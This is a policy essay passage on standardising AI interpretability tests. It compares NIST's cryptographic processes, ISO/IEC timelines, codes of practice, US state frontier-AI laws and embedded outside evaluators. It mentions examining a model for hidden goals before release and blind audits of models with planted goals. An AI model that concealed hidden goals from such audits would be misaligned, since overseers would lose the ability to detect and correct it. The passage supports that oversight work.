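Cryptographic methods also change more slowly than interpretability methods. NIST called for quantum-resistant algorithms in 2016 and issued the first standards almost eight years later, after researchers had publicly attacked the candidates. NIST updates its lists of approved methods often enough to need a separate document, but it adds each new method only after years of scrutiny. If interpretability methods had to meet the same bar, the list would probably be empty. A list of approved *tests* looks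 more realistic, because a test can be informative even when every existing method does badly on it.

NIST can change its lists after consultation, without the vote of national members that a consensus committee needs. Under European law, the Commission checks a particular text before citing it, so a list that changed afterwards could contain tests that no official had seen. Each update would presumably need a new check, and the Commission took an average of 0.7 years over citation in 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC. That is much faster than repeating the whole 6.1-year process, but still slow for a list of planted hints that models may learn to recognise within months.

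Validation can take more than a year even in the cryptographic system, where laboratories test a specific version of a module. A company that updates its model every few weeks could not wait that long each time. An AI standard would have to specify which updates require a full new test and which need only a short one.

### The risk of standardising too early

Some interpretability methods could also enter a standard too early and then be hard to remove. Once a standard requires a method, companies buy tools for it, auditors train in it, and customers write it into contracts. Many of these people, or their employers, can then vote on whether to replace it. If the standard gives a presumption of conformity, a provider that prefers a better method also has to justify its choice to the authorities, while a competitor that uses the weaker method in the standard does not.

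Cryptography has a bad example of a standard lagging behind research. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. In August 2007 two researchers at Microsoft showed that whoever chose certain constants in the method could have kept secret information that would let them predict its output. NIST did not advise against using the method until September 2013, after press reports suggested that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened it. NIST took even longer to remove it from the approved methods.

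That case involved suspected sabotage rather than immature science, so it doesn't show how often ordinary mistakes persist. But it shows that being able to replace a list offers no protection unless somebody has a duty to act on new evidence. A list of tests for explanations could include such a duty: "If two independent laboratories report that a test gives misleading results, the maintainer shall suspend it within 60 days or publish its reasons for keeping it."

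Buscemi and colleagues propose checking whether a system uses "recognised" local explanation techniques to explain its decisions, which today would mostly mean methods like SHAP and LIME. Providers of high-risk systems might then use these methods on language models, which they weren't designed for, because a recognised technique is easier to defend to an auditor than a more accurate but unfamiliar one.

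Guidance does less harm than a requirement when it becomes outdated. The list of methods in TS 6254 is only guidance, so no provider has to use an outdated method, but readers who rely on an old list miss newer methods. This is a good reason to publish immature material as a Technical Specification or Technical Report and wait before turning it into requirements.

Drafters can also use the fear of locking in a bad method as an excuse to standardise nothing. They can require providers to name their method, keep the old version of a model for a set period, and report all their test results without first settling how best to explain a model. Those requirements would hardly favour one research programme over another.

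### Faster routes

Standards bodies and governments have several ways to publish something sooner than a full harmonised standard.

| Route | An example | Time it took | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Draft | NIST's documentation template | 16 months to a first public draft | A standards body still has to develop it |
| Technical Specification | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | 44 to 56 months | Hardly faster than a full standard |
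| Profile | The default profile in NIST's template | No separate record | Anyone can write a lenient one |
| Code of practice | The EU's code for general-purpose models | About 9 months | No presumption of conformity |

NIST launched the Zero Drafts project in March 2025 to shorten the early stages of standards development, when a committee has a proposal but little text. NIST asks the public to suggest topics, picks one, and publishes a concept paper or outline. It then writes a full draft, revises it in response to comments, and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. A committee that starts from a thorough draft can presumably skip some of the months it would otherwise spend writing a first one.

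How much time that saves is unknown. In his slides on the project, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz reports work on two of the four topics that NIST first offered and presents faster development as something the pilot has yet to demonstrate. If SC 42 accepted the documentation template as a project in early 2027, the template would reach approval by early 2030 under the usual 36-month limit. Even a head start of a whole year would only bring that forward to 2029.

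NIST also chooses topics with "a science-backed body of work", which probably rules out most of interpretability for now. The project's other draft, on testing and evaluation, will set out a general framework without specific test methods. That should help it last, but assessors will need to find those methods elsewhere.

ISO and IEC offer Technical Specifications for subjects that are still developing. If the format was meant to save time, TS 6254 was a disappointment, because it took about as long as the taxonomy, which is a full International Standard. One example can't show that the format is slow in general. The experts may have found explainability a hard subject, or had too little time for it.

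Profiles are more promising. A group of banks and regulators could write one for loan decisions in a few months and revise it every year without changing the general standard underneath. But a profile's authority depends entirely on who adopts it. It could determine which products banks buy if a financial regulator endorses it, but it might have no effect if nobody does.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models shows how fast a different process can be. Independent experts began work on it at the end of September 2024, taking comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The chairs could settle disagreements by writing the next draft themselves, which the convenor of a standards committee cannot do. They also had a legal deadline, which they missed by about two months.

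The code of practice was quicker to produce than a harmonised standard, but it has less legal force. Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, and therefore removes the Commission's power to approve them through an implementing act. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission and member states have judged adequate. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models is on the way, so the code is the only document of its kind for Larkspur 5.

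On 6 October 2026 the European Commission also proposed a regulation to reform the standards process itself, which it says would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the regulation would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim outputs to support claims of conformity, and bring in other organisations for urgent or specialised work. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026), of the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, welcomes the plan and says one problem with the present system is that it is poorly suited to fast-moving software.

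The proposal still has to pass the European Parliament and the Council. Four years would also be three times as long as the period between the first influential paper on sparse autoencoders and serious doubts about them. For interpretability, the provision on interim outputs could matter more than the shorter average, because it might let a provider use a test method before the committee agreed on the rest of the document.

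### What fills the gap

While the committees work, some American states require developers to write down their own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year, and explain any significant change within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards. Developers can describe this more fully once relevant standards exist, so the law may create some demand for them.

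New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). California allows 15 days for incident reports.

A yearly review cycle is much faster than ISO/IEC's five-year one, and a developer can adopt a new interpretability method in its framework as soon as it trusts one. But each developer writes its own criteria. An assessor could check whether Larkspur 5's developer kept its promise to examine the model for hidden goals before release. A rival that had promised only to "consider interpretability evidence where useful" could keep its promise with almost no work. California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, which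 makes a published promise worth more than a voluntary one, but the rule doesn't make different developers' promises comparable.

Both laws mainly address severe harm. Neither requires a developer to explain its model's outputs, so they give a refused loan applicant no right to an explanation.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditors will have to decide what counts as adequate evidence about a model. Without shared test methods, two audit firms could reach different conclusions about the same developer.

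Some developers have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

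Embedded evaluators avoid several problems that slow committees down. They can examine the internal activity of a closed model, which outsiders can't record, and they can stop using a method the week someone discredits it. Two of OpenAI's four assessors, Transluce and Goodfire, specialise in tools for understanding what happens inside models.

The comparison with bank examiners makes this arrangement look stronger than it is in one respect, because a bank can't choose its examiner or end the arrangement, whereas these developers agreed to theirs voluntarily. The evaluators also apply their own expertise rather than a published procedure, so a reader has to trust their judgement. If METR found nothing worrying in a model, nobody could say whether another team would have agreed, or how often METR misses a real problem.

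The evaluators are still well placed to produce the evidence a standard would need. OpenAI could have Apollo Research and Transluce separately run blind audits of the same set of models, some with planted goals, and compare their verdicts. METR works at both companies, so it could run the same procedure on both developers' models. If the teams published their procedures and results, a committee could start from a test with known error rates, and the developers could keep their models secret.
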